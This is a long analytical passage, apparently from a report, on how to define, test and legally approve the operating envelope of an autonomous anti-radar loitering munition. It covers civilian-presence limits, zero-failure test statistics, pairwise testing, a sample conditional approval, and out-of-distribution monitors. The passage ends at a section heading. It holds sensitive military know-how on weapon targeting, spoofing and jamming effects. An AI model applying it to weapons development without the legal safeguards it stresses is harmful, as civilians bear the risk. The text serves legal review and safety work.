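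Suppose civilian vehicles average 30 km/h in a straight line. In a 40-minute search they could cover 20 km, so any vehicle that starts within 20 km of the square could enter it before the search ends. To know what might drive in, headquarters would need to watch about 2,157 km². That is the 100 km² square, plus 4 × 10 × 20 = 800 km² for a 20 km strip along its four sides and π × 20² ≈ 1,257 km² for the rounded corners. Cutting the search to ten minutes, a 75% reduction, shrinks this region by more than 80%, to about 379 km². Travel on real roads is slower and less direct, so these areas are upper estimates.

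Position error also reduces the usable area. If the weapon's estimate of its position may be wrong by up to 250 m, the weapon is certain to be inside the area only when that estimate is at least 250 m from every edge. This reduces a 10 km × 10 km area to 9.5 km × 9.5 km, or about 90 km².

The example weapon can strike only once because it explodes when it does. Headquarters still has to limit the total, since twelve such weapons in one square can make twelve strikes. The ICRC recommends limiting the number of strikes in a single operation, partly because the commander has to judge all of them in advance. It allows some strikes to share a justification. When a belligerent sends loitering munitions against radars as part of a wider attack on an air-defence system, it may weigh the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. Without such a connection, each strike needs its own justification.

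### Terrain, weather, sensors and links

Terrain is best specified by map category, such as open fields or woodland, because headquarters can check it before launch and the weapon can check it in flight if it can determine its position. The categories should be based on what causes the recogniser to make errors, which may differ from the distinctions mapmakers use. For example, a map may class both a solar farm and a wheat field as open ground, but the recogniser may make more errors over one than the other.

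Khastgir's document supplies measures that an operating envelope can use for weather and light. It gives wind as an average plus a gust measured over three seconds, and the envelope for a small aircraft needs limits on both. It defines day as 2,000 lux or more and night as less than 1 lux, and records the sun's height and direction separately. It defines visibility as the distance over which air cuts a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. Khastgir warns that this measure applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. An infrared camera therefore needs its own limit.

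Weather forecasts give headquarters the average conditions across a district. The weapon can estimate local conditions, but it does so with the same camera that fog degrades.

Sensor and navigation health includes position error, dirt on the lens and camera faults. The weapon can measure most of these, but an enemy who broadcasts false satellite signals can give it a precise but wrong position. If the signals shift its estimate by 3 km along one side of the square, 30 km² of its search takes place outside the approved area, while its own record shows full compliance. Khastgir's taxonomy lists zones where tall buildings block positioning signals. Those zones are fixed, but a jammer on a lorry can move several times in an afternoon.

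The useful measures of communications are how long a message takes and how often it fails to arrive. Boulanin and colleagues note that the delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. If a weapon's dive lasts eight seconds and a message takes ten, a cancellation sent during the dive will arrive too late. While the link works, the weapon and the operator can both measure the delay, but neither can predict when the link will fail.

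The operating envelope can also specify how many people must supervise the weapons. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula from Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, in which the number of people needed equals the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads plus one safety officer. Four weapons with one warhead each would need nine people, if each warhead counts as a payload. Many armies buy autonomous weapons to avoid needing that many people, so a limit that requires only "human supervision" may leave one tired operator supervising all four.

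### Target class

For the example weapon, the target class is a list of three vehicle types. The recogniser estimates whether an object belongs to one of them, so the weapon measures this parameter with the same component whose errors the envelope is supposed to control. Headquarters has to supply information that a camera cannot, such as whether an ally or a museum has a vehicle of one of these types.

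The operating envelope should list look-alikes as well as targets, including the tractors, excavators and other tracked machines common in the area, with the recogniser's error rate for each. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate an autonomous weapon without knowing whether anything besides enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike, and if so what. A list of targets alone does not provide that knowledge. The envelope should also exclude places where the weapon is likely to encounter machines it was not tested on, such as ski resorts if the tests did not include snow groomers.

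Air-defence vehicles suit this kind of list because they are military objectives by nature. But a burnt-out launcher also matches the profile, even though destroying it would bring no military advantage and could harm a farmer towing it away.

Civilian objects in military use fit the target-class row much less well, because they give the envelope writer no stable pattern to enter. Like the bus in the earlier example, they can lose their military status before the strike, and they can also look exactly like protected objects. The ICRC describes a utility truck that soldiers have taken over, with the same shape as the trucks civilians are fleeing in. A better camera would not help, because the difference is who is using the truck and for what.

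People who surrender are harder still, because their status can change within seconds. The law protects anyone who has clearly surrendered but prescribes no single way to surrender. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle may produce much the same sensor data as one about to raise it. Reviewers should not assume that a system that recognises people can also detect that someone is wounded or surrendering. Conn and colleagues would have testers check for this ability.

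Autonomous attacks on people differ from artillery fire on a trench, which is lawful even though the crew cannot see every soldier. An artillery commander chooses a position and a moment and can check the latest reports before firing, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge people who have not yet appeared, at times the weapon will determine. An envelope for attacks on people would therefore depend on a value that nobody can know in time, which supports the ICRC's call to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

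The example weapon only partly avoids the problem, because its targets have crews. If a crew climbs down with a white flag, the recogniser will still detect the vehicle's tracks and radar mast. The crew are no longer lawful targets, though the vehicle may be. No row in the table covers this case, and a supervisor can deal with it only if the link works and the camera shows the people clearly.

### Civilian presence

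The ICRC has proposed limiting autonomous weapons to places without civilians. An operating envelope can define those places by population density, an evacuated zone or a count from the weapon's sensors.

A density estimate is useful for planning but doesn't show where people are. Suppose 200 civilians live in the example weapon's 100 km² and its warhead can harm anyone within 30 m, an area of about 0.0028 km². At the average density of 2 people per km², a strike would be expected to have 0.006 people within range. If all 200 live in one village of 0.5 km², the average across the whole area is still 2 people per km², but the village has 400 per km², and a strike there would be expected to have 1.1 people within range. Using the average also assumes that targets and civilians occupy separate places, when both tend to use roads.

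Whether a zone has been evacuated is a yes-or-no condition that headquarters can check, but it is harder to confirm that everyone left. If 98% of a district's 5,000 inhabitants leave, 100 remain, and they are likely to include people too old or ill to travel. Others return to feed animals. Civilians who stay keep their legal protection, and as Boulanin and colleagues stress, controlling the environment does not relieve users of their duty to judge each attack. Such control is also hard to achieve for the example weapon, because an army can fence and patrol its own territory, but air-defence vehicles are usually in the enemy's.

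A sensor count is current, but it includes only the people the camera can see. Suppose the camera detects 90% of people in the open and none indoors, and a farm has two people in the yard and four in the house. The chance of a zero count is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. At night, with all six indoors, the count is always zero. A sensor count should therefore be able only to prevent a strike. The weapon holds fire if the camera detects anyone, but an attack after a zero count must still be justified by the earlier conditions.

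A strict writer would combine all three and shrink the area. Nobody can guarantee that 100 km² of enemy farmland will stay free of civilians for 40 minutes, but a surveillance drone might be able to watch a 2 km by 2 km square throughout the search. That would cut the searched area by 96%, a serious drawback when the targets move. An army that keeps the larger square should at least stop describing it as free of civilians and record that it expects some there.

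### Countermeasures

Countermeasures are hard to rank on a numerical scale. The draft's three levels suggest one, but a recogniser that copes with inflatable decoys may fail on an unfamiliar net, so a weapon that works at "level 3" may not handle every countermeasure that sounds milder. Each level needs a list of what the testers used, down to the type of net and the density of the smoke. Under Khastgir's rule about broad categories, a developer who writes "smoke: yes" has promised that the weapon works in every kind of smoke.

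The ICRC expects users to understand how an autonomous weapon reacts to deception and other defensive action. It compares this with guided bombs, whose users already need to know whether smoke will block a laser or false signals will mislead satellite guidance. Headquarters can meet part of that duty by studying captured equipment and earlier attacks. The weapon can detect some interference, such as a burst of radio noise. The attacking side won't know about a device that the enemy uses for the first time, so no list of countermeasures can include it.

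Unlike weather, countermeasures also change in response to the weapon. Conn and colleagues observe that a recognition system may lead people to change their appearance with disguises, camouflage or decoys. Publishing the list of countermeasures tested would therefore show an enemy which ones the testers left out. A state has a fair reason to keep the list secret, but its legal reviewers and commanders still need to read it.

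The list should record each countermeasure and its effect on the weapon. A net that makes a launcher look like a hedge can cause the weapon to overlook it, which is a military loss but usually no danger to civilians. False navigation signals that move the search over a town can cause false engagements. The envelope should be strictest about false engagements, even where the army worries more about missed targets.

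### Repairing a badly worded limit

Suppose the tests go badly over snow and the reviewers remove snow cover from the draft. Someone then writes:

> The weapon shall not be used in heavy snow.

In Khastgir's categories, heavy snow is falling snow that reduces visibility below 0.5 km. On a clear January morning with 30 cm of snow on the ground, no snow is falling, so the commander may launch. Yet snow on the ground is what led the recogniser to mistake tractors for targets in the earlier example. The sentence also leaves open who checks for snow, when, and what happens if nobody knows. A better version, again with invented numbers, would be:

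> The commander may launch only if an image taken no more than six hours earlier shows snow on less than 5% of the search area, and the forecast shows no snowfall before the search ends. The weapon may not strike while it measures visibility below 1 km.

This version assigns snow on the ground to headquarters and snow in the air to both headquarters and the weapon, and it treats missing information as a reason not to launch. It still leaves a gap, because 5% of 100 km² is 5 km², and in a thaw that could be one unbroken stretch of shaded valley where a crew might park a launcher. Applying the 5% to each square kilometre would close the gap.

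## Testing a weapon inside its envelope and approving it on conditions

Someone has to decide how much testing is enough to keep a level in the example weapon's draft envelope. Ten trials without a mistake give little reason to trust a weapon, and 300 give more. A short calculation shows how much more, and why a legal reviewer should not apply the result to conditions that the testers left out.

### What a clean series of trials supports

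In each trial, the weapon flies a complete attack run, without its explosive, against one look-alike such as a tractor, and decides on its own whether to dive. A run includes many looks, so error rates per run are not comparable with the rates per look used earlier. Let p be the unknown chance that a run ends in a false engagement. If the runs are independent and p is the same in each, the chance that n runs produce no false engagement is (1 − p)ⁿ.

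After n clean runs, testers want to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value that would make a clean series less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper limit. After 300 clean runs it is 1%, so the testers can report a rate "below 1%". After ten clean runs the approximation gives 30% and the exact formula 26%. The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were 1% or more, at most one in twenty series of 300 runs would come out clean. The figure does not mean that this weapon's rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%.

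The same formula gives the number of trials needed to demonstrate a target failure rate. In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) applied it to software that estimates shoppers' ages at tills. For 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 5%, 0.5% and 0.2%, they needed about 60, 600 and 1,500 trials without a failure. They treat these figures as a rule of thumb because real software fails more often on some faces than on others. They also set the software's decision threshold after seeing the test results, which they acknowledge can make it look more reliable than it is. A weapon's developers should set the threshold before testing begins.

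Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes many tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 test demands for 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the target for the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. The formula gives about 46,000.

A rate of 1% may still be far too high. At that rate, a weapon that makes one run at each of ten tractors during a search has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of at least one false engagement. Weapons law specifies no acceptable rate. A reviewer who wants evidence that the rate is below 0.1% has to ask for about 3,000 test runs with no false engagements.

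A single false engagement in 300 runs raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. To bring the limit below 1%, the testers then need about 473 runs in total, with no further errors. They may not start again and report only the next clean series. A weapon with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing one series of 300, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five. Reviewers therefore need the results of every series, including abandoned ones.

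### The tested mix

The limit applies only to the mix of conditions tested, since a different mix can change the error rate, as it did in the earlier winter campaign. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that to estimate how often software will fail in service, testers must draw each case with the probability it has in real operation. Engineers call these probabilities the operational profile.

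*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes two careful testers who score the same program at 94% and 86% because they chose different mixes of cat and dog pictures. Either tester could correct the figure by reweighting the results to match the real mix. Wiesbrock proposes attaching a probability to each part of the ODD and drawing the test cases accordingly.

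Reweighting works only for conditions in which the testers made enough runs. Suppose 285 of the 300 clean runs took place over green fields and 15 over snow. The upper limit on the error rate is still 1% for the whole mix, but it is 18% for the snow runs alone. If the weapon dived on one tractor in twenty over snow, all 15 snow runs would still come out clean 46% of the time.

Runs also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 300 in ten seconds, but if they all show the same tractor from the same side, they are closer to one trial than to 300. Similarly, if testers fly 30 runs at each of ten tractors and the errors depend mainly on the model of tractor, they have something like ten trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 26%. A test report should give the number of different machines, sites and days as well as the number of runs.

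### Covering 243 combinations

To support "below 1%" in every one of the draft envelope's 243 combinations (five test parameters at three levels each), the testers would need 243 × 300 = 72,900 clean runs. At twenty runs a day, that would take ten years. Even then, if 100 of the 243 had a true rate of 1%, about five of those would produce a clean series and stay in the envelope.

Software testers often reduce such numbers by pairwise testing, in which every value of each parameter meets every value of every other parameter at least once. Five parameters form ten pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, which makes 90 to cover. Eleven runs are enough:

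| Run | Terrain | Visibility | Season | Exposure | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fields | Over 5 km | Green | Full view | None |
| 2 | Woodland | 2–5 km | Green | Up to half hidden | Decoys or jamming |
| 3 | Villages | 2–5 km | Bare | Full view | Nets or smoke |
| 4 | Woodland | 1–2 km | Bare | Up to half hidden | None |
| 5 | Fields | 2–5 km | Snow | Up to half hidden | Nets or smoke |
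| 6 | Woodland | Over 5 km | Bare | Mostly hidden | Nets or smoke |
| 7 | Villages | 1–2 km | Green | Mostly hidden | Nets or smoke |
| 8 | Woodland | 1–2 km | Snow | Full view | Decoys or jamming |
| 9 | Villages | 2–5 km | Snow | Mostly hidden | None |
| 10 | Fields | 1–2 km | Bare | Mostly hidden | Decoys or jamming |
| 11 | Villages | Over 5 km | Snow | Up to half hidden | Decoys or jamming |

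These runs would include the earlier case in which camouflage nets confuse the recogniser only over bare ground (runs 3 and 6). They miss many problems that arise only when three conditions occur together. The five parameters have 270 three-way combinations, and eleven runs can include at most 110 of them. For example, no run in the table covers the ordinary situation of a tractor in full view in a snow-covered village.

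Pairwise testing also doesn't measure the overall error rate. Wiesbrock objects that combinatorial tests of learned systems have no valid statistical meaning without information about how often each condition occurs. Repeating each of the eleven combinations 300 times (3,300 runs) would support a claim that the error rate is below 1% in those eleven, but would leave the other 232 untested. Testers can sensibly use the eleven to look for weak spots early, then measure the error rate on runs drawn from the conditions the army expects.

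### Between the tested points

No programme tests every value, so testers always have to assume how the weapon behaves between the values they test. If it performs well at 2 km and 5 km visibility, they will probably accept it at 3 km. That is reasonable if the error rate changes gradually and has no peak in between. The range of an electric motor usually changes this way as the air gets colder, and engineers can explain why.

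A learned recogniser could do well over bare soil and over full snow but badly in a thaw, when dark patches in the snow resemble camouflage paint. Wiesbrock mentions a well-known image of a panda that a classifier labelled as a gibbon, and warns that people can probably always find such counterexamples. Wiesbrock also uses a "uniformity hypothesis", the assumption that one case in a category is about as hard as another, to decide when to stop subdividing an ODD. For the example weapon, targets on "bare ground" would have to be about as easy to recognise on ploughed clay as on pale gravel.

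Testers can check such assumptions by predicting the error rate at a few intermediate points and then flying runs there. If the predictions fail, the reviewers should approve only the tested points and a narrow band around them. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, warns that without a technical explanation, an opaque system's good record of distinguishing civilians from combatants "may be more luck than judgement". A long series of runs without errors is good evidence against luck for the tested mix of conditions, but the missing explanation matters when a reviewer wants to approve conditions outside that mix.

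### What simulation adds and hides

A computer could simulate all 72,900 runs in a small fraction of the ten years. In simulation, testers can also change one condition while holding the others fixed, and show the recogniser scenes that nobody could safely stage, such as a family sheltering beside a launcher.

Makers of military aircraft already combine simulation with live tests. Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design I* (Lieber Institute at West Point, 2026) describes how the American company Anduril tests its autonomy software. Anduril starts with software simulations, connects real hardware to the simulation, and then checks the results in flights that mix real and simulated elements. In February 2026, one of its uncrewed aircraft switched in mid-flight between Anduril's software and software from another company, Shield AI, and completed the same mission points under both. Mako considers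 the resulting records useful for legal review. They are evidence that the software is interchangeable, but such a flight does not measure how often a recogniser mistakes a tractor for a launcher. Both systems also leave the decision to use lethal force to a human.

An upper limit calculated from simulated runs applies only to the simulator. If its programmers made the snow too clean and white, every run contains the same mistake, and a million more will not reveal it. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, consider it almost impossible to build a dataset that captures a whole operating environment, and do not think that simulations can fully reproduce battle. In the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), Mako adds that jamming makes validation especially difficult.

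Testers can still find where a simulator is wrong by flying some of the simulated scenes for real. Suppose the simulator predicts one false engagement per 1,000 runs over snow, and 60 live runs produce three. If the prediction were right, three or more would occur in only about 3 of every 100,000 sets of 60 runs. The testers should then discard the simulated results for snow, though they might keep the results for green fields if live runs there agree with them.

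### The Air Force test of 2021

A US Air Force test shows how a recogniser can fail when conditions change. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed in its December news round-up, reported Major General Daniel Simpson's account of the test. An experimental program performed well at first, when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. When it was then given data from a different sensor and had to find several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence in its answers remained at 90%.

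Simpson blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the published account does not establish which change caused the problem. Pairwise tests might have helped separate their effects. The account also does not give the number of trials.

The case is five years old and involved an experimental program, so the 25% is weak evidence of how a current recogniser would score, but the reason for the failure is still relevant. Researchers can collect more pictures of pedestrians for driverless cars, but Defense One noted that photographing Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles is much harder. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images. More recently, a Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting works in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". This is a manufacturer's opinion rather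 than a test result, but manufacturers have little reason to understate what their products can do.

The gap between 90% and 25% is the most useful detail for a reviewer because it shows that a recogniser's own confidence cannot replace trials in the conditions where the army wants to use it.

### How a legal review works

Article 36 requires a legal review but does not specify who should carry it out or how. Fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, according to a count that Buchan cites. In *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, written for the ICRC, Lawand (2006) compared the procedures of the six states that had disclosed them. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used committees, while Australia and the United States each gave the job to a senior military lawyer who consulted specialists. SIPRI (2017) later compiled the procedures of nine countries, including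 Britain, Germany and Switzerland.

Lawand recommends drawing on military, medical, technical and environmental experts as well as lawyers. Buchan thinks reviewers need not be technical experts themselves but must understand the training and test results well enough to judge them. A commander with a legal adviser could in principle conduct a review in the field, but Buchan doubts that this would work for complicated AI, and an upper limit for snow, for example, would be hard to check from a command post.

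The duty to review a weapon begins at the study stage, when the example weapon has no test results and the reviewers can only set out the evidence they will want. During development they can examine the first trials. Lawand thinks they should have the power to order more tests, so a reviewer who finds only 15 snow runs could ask for another 285. The state should complete a review before it signs a production contract. A state that buys the weapon abroad must do its own review before the purchase and may not rely on the seller's or another government's view of its legality. It can use their test data, but data from a dry country will be of limited use to a buyer with long winters.

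In *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, Boulanin sees the cost of this work as a strong incentive for states to cooperate. Secrecy hinders that cooperation, as does proprietary code, which according to Mako limits what government reviewers can examine.

Reviewers assess a weapon's "normal or expected use", a phrase from the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, under which a state does not have to foresee every possible misuse. A soldier who shoots prisoners with a rifle is clearly misusing it, but the test is harder to apply when an army buys the example weapon for a region that has snow for four months of the year. If the manual bans winter use, a January launch is formally misuse, but officers with no other weapon for the job will probably be tempted to launch anyway. A reviewer should treat winter use as expected unless the army can explain how it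 will prevent it. Assaad and Dorsey describe a related problem, "intention creep", in which users find new purposes for an approved system. Project Maven, an American program, began as a tool for analysing video and later acquired targeting functions.

### From the review to the launch checklist

Because Article 36 covers weapons that would be unlawful in "some or all circumstances", a reviewer can do more than simply approve or reject a weapon. Lawand describes two other options. Reviewers can require changes to the weapon before they approve it, or approve it with restrictions on its use, which the armed forces then have to write into its operating procedures or rules of engagement (the orders on when and how soldiers may use force). For the example weapon, a change could be software that prevents strikes in poor visibility, and a restriction could be an order not to launch over snow.

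Lawand also recommends an archive of all decisions, so that reviewers can treat similar weapons consistently and compare a modified weapon with the original. Australia keeps a register with a copy of every review. Buchan notes that many reviews remain classified. The restrictions are of little use if the people who launch the weapon can't see them. At a 2023 expert meeting that Buchan cites, several participants wanted users and their legal advisers to know the conditions the reviewers had considered.

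Restrictions can weaken as officials copy them from one document to the next. A reviewer may exclude areas with snow on the ground, a manual writer may shorten this to "not for heavy snow", and the rules of engagement may mention only "suitable weather", which is too vague for a commander to apply. The simplest protection is to copy the reviewers' wording exactly and to program into the weapon every limit it can measure.

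### Reviewing the decisions the weapon makes

A traditional review establishes whether soldiers can use a weapon lawfully, and leaves distinction, proportionality and precautions in a particular attack to the commander. This division works for a howitzer, but an autonomous weapon carries out part of the targeting itself, so a review limited to the first question omits much of what could go wrong.

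Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, proposes an additional "functional review" in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). Reviewers would identify each targeting function the software performs, the legal rules that apply to it, the standard it must meet and the settings in which it will operate. They would then examine its performance in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations, and decide how much human control it needs. Copeland expects some weapons to perform a function lawfully in some situations but not others. Australia added this step to its review guide and planned in March 2024 to test it over the next 12 to 24 months.

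The idea builds on earlier work by Sanders and Copeland (2020), who argued in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that reviews should restrict these weapons wherever they cannot comply with the law predictably and reliably. In *The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders argued that reviews should continue throughout a weapon's life, whereas Buchan would require a new review only after a material change.

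Buchan describes the review as a "dyadic process", in which reviewers tell commanders how to use a weapon lawfully. In one example, an armed robotic vehicle distinguishes civilians from combatants accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only in conditions where it is accurate. If technical experts cannot show that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure, Buchan would consider stricter conditions, such as defensive use only, a stable environment or direct human control. If those are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to refuse approval.

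Buchan's vehicle example is very close to an operating envelope, but it also shows what a checklist leaves out. The tests covered slow driving in good weather and fast driving in bad weather, but not slow driving in rain. A checklist that treats speed and weather separately may leave a commander to guess about that combination.

### Whose problem the conditions become

The main argument for conditional approval is that it matches the evidence. A state that has tested a weapon over green fields has evidence of how it performs there, and both an unconditional approval and a complete ban would go beyond that evidence. Reviewers also already recommend restrictions on lawful weapons. For example, they advise against using mortars near civilians unless the military advantage justifies it, without concluding that mortars are unlawful.

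Critics worry that reviewers will leave their doubts for the user to resolve. Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the treaty provision, considers national reviews insufficient for autonomous weapons. In a separate briefing, it calls for a specific legal duty to ensure human control because it thinks reviewers cannot evaluate these weapons effectively without one. Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that suggest targets, could in principle pass a formal review, although the way soldiers use them can still cause unlawful harm.

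The comparison with the mortar is weaker than it looks, because an officer can see a village on a map and roughly understands what a mortar shell does to it, but cannot judge whether a thaw will confuse a recogniser. A condition such as "use only where the recogniser is reliable" lets the state keep the weapon while shifting the legal risk to the officer. Buchan expects clear conditions to help soldiers avoid responsibility for war crimes, and they may, but a state could also use the same conditions after a bad strike to argue that the officer broke the rules.

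Conditional approval is sound when someone can check each condition in time. The approval should specify who or what will do the checking, what will be measured and how old the information can be, and it should forbid a launch when the information is missing. If a strike would be lawful only under a condition that nobody can check, the reviewers should refuse approval or impose a different restriction. Australia's guide, as quoted by Buchan, uses the formula "Generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". This wording is too weak for the purpose because a commander can take a consideration into account and still not follow it.

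Conditional approval could also reward thin testing. A developer could run a few summer trials, obtain a narrow approval and rely on wartime pressure to widen it. A narrow envelope makes the weapon less valuable to its buyer, which gives the developer a reason to test more, but this incentive disappears if the army treats the limits as a formality.

### A sample approval

Suppose tests of the eleven pairwise combinations suggest that the example weapon does badly in villages, over snow, in visibility below 2 km, and when the enemy uses decoys or jamming. The reviewers remove those levels. They must keep all three levels of exposure, because the attackers don't know before the search how well hidden an object will be. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations and 14,400 runs, which four teams could complete in six months if each did twenty runs a day.

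If all the runs are clean, they support "below 1%" in each combination and about 0.02% for an equal mix of them. The reviewers do not know which combination a search will meet, so they use the higher figure and allow no more than five look-alikes in the area. With one run at each, the chance of a false engagement is then at most about 5%, if the 1% limit holds. Whether that is low enough is a legal judgement that the statistics cannot make, and many reviewers would demand longer tests. The approval might read as follows, with every number invented:

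> 1. The armed forces may use this weapon against the three types of tracked air-defence vehicle in Annex A, under the conditions below. The reviewers make no finding of lawfulness for other conditions, and nobody may use the weapon in them.
>
> 2. The evidence consists of 14,400 live runs against the look-alikes in Annex B, 300 in each of 48 combinations of conditions, with software version 3. The weapon never dived on a look-alike. At 95% confidence, this supports a rate below 1% per run in each combination. The evidence does not cover machines not listed in Annex B, or nets and smoke not listed in Annex C.
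>
> 3. The commander may launch only if headquarters confirms that:
>    - the search area measures at most 10 km by 10 km and contains open fields or woodland but no village;
>    - an image no more than six hours old shows snow on less than 5% of every square kilometre, and the forecast shows no snowfall and at least 2 km visibility until the search ends;
>    - it knows of no civilians in the area, from information that will be at most two hours old at the last possible strike;
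>    - it knows of no friendly, neutral or museum vehicle of the three types in the area, and of at most five look-alikes, all listed in Annex B;
>    - it has no report of decoys or satellite jamming there, or of nets or smoke not listed in Annex C;
>    - no more than four of these weapons will search the area in the same operation.
>
> 4. If headquarters cannot confirm every point, the commander may not launch.
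>
> 5. The manufacturer shall program the weapon not to strike if more than 40 minutes have passed since activation, if its estimated position is less than 250 m inside the edge of the area, if its possible position error reaches 250 m, or if it measures visibility below 2 km.
>
> 6. The army shall copy paragraphs 1 to 5 word for word into the operating manual, the rules of engagement and the launch checklist, and shall give the annexes to every commander who may order a launch.
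>
> 7. This approval does not replace the commander's own judgement that the attack is lawful. It ends if anyone changes the recognition software.

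## How a weapon detects that conditions have left the envelope

The sample approval requires the manufacturer to program the weapon not to strike once the time, its position or the visibility passes a set value. This works for limits that engineers can express as numbers, but nobody can do that for "looks unlike the training images", the condition that led the recogniser to mistake tractors for launchers over snow.

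The weapon's run-time monitor needs two kinds of check to detect, during operation, whether conditions are still inside the envelope. One compares measurements with the declared limits. The other, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, compares the sensor's input with the data used to train the recogniser. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats OOD detection as only one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, the context, the flow of data and the model's speed and outputs.

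### Checking the declared limits

A direct monitor is a short list of comparisons that an engineer can read and test. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) notes that such rule-based monitors can be verified and certified. That is a good reason to use them for any numerical limit.

Every check except the clock is subject to measurement error, so the monitor has to stop the weapon before the measured value reaches the limit. The sample approval does this for position by keeping the weapon 250 m inside the edge of the area, but it has no such margin for visibility. Suppose the weapon estimates visibility from the contrast of a distant treeline, and the true value may be up to 20% lower than the estimate. When the weapon measures 2 km, the true visibility could be 1.6 km, which the tests did not cover. The weapon has to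 measure at least 2.5 km to be sure that visibility is at least 2 km.

The weapon can check the link by sending numbered messages and timing the replies. If it allows five seconds for a reply, a jammer can cut the link up to five seconds before the monitor registers the loss, which is most of an eight-second dive.

Navigation integrity means that there are grounds to trust the weapon's estimate of its own position. A common check compares the satellite position with inertial navigation, which adds up the weapon's accelerations and turns and uses no outside signal that an enemy could fake. The check would catch a sudden false shift of 3 km at once but might miss a gradual one. If the inertial estimate can drift by 10 m a minute, a false signal that shifts the satellite position by 9 m a minute stays within the expected drift. After 25 minutes the allowance for drift reaches 250 m, and the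 comparison can no longer confirm that the position error is within the approved limit. The army would have to add another reference, such as matching the ground to a stored map, or shorten the 40-minute search.

The draft envelope also sets no limit on the angle from which the weapon views the target, though the weapon could easily calculate that angle from its height and the direction of its camera. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks on radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. Networks trained on a single angle scored 83–89% at that angle. At angles missing from the training set, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Adding more training angles without more data did not help. A camera may be less sensitive to angle than radar, but testers can measure how much its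 accuracy drops.

### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

A recogniser turns each image into a list of numbers called features, and then turns the features into one score per class, called a logit. Most OOD methods calculate a single number from the features or logits and raise an alarm if it passes a threshold.

The simplest method uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The softmax formula converts the logits z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that add up to 1:

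pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class, and a low value triggers the alarm. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.8 and the logits for launcher, tractor and lorry are 6, 2 and 1. The MSP is 403.4 / (403.4 + 7.4 + 2.7) = 0.98, so there is no alarm. With logits of 3, 2.5 and 2, the MSP is 0.51, which triggers the alarm.

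MSP depends only on the differences between logits. An image with logits of 2, −2 and −3 also gets 0.98, although every class has much weaker support than in the first image. The energy score keeps that information:

E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

It is −6.02 for the first image and −2.02 for the weaker one. Higher energy means a less familiar image.

The Mahalanobis method works on the features. Developers calculate the average feature list μ_c for each class c in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features normally vary and how far they vary together. For a new image with features f, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

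D² = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ scales each gap relative to normal variation. If two features vary independently, one typically by 1 and the other by 4, a gap of 4 adds 16 to the score in the first feature but only 1 in the second.

An ensemble is a group of recognisers that developers train separately on the same task. Its disagreement score uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly:

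disagreement = H(average of the members' p) − average of the members' H(p)

If one member assigns 90% to a launcher and 10% to a tractor, and another assigns the reverse, their average is 50–50 and the disagreement is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both members assign 50–50, the disagreement is zero, because both rate the image as equally ambiguous. It is also zero if both assign the same high probability to a launcher when the image shows a snow groomer. Running five members takes about five times the computing of one, which matters on a small aircraft.

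### Choosing a threshold and grading a detector

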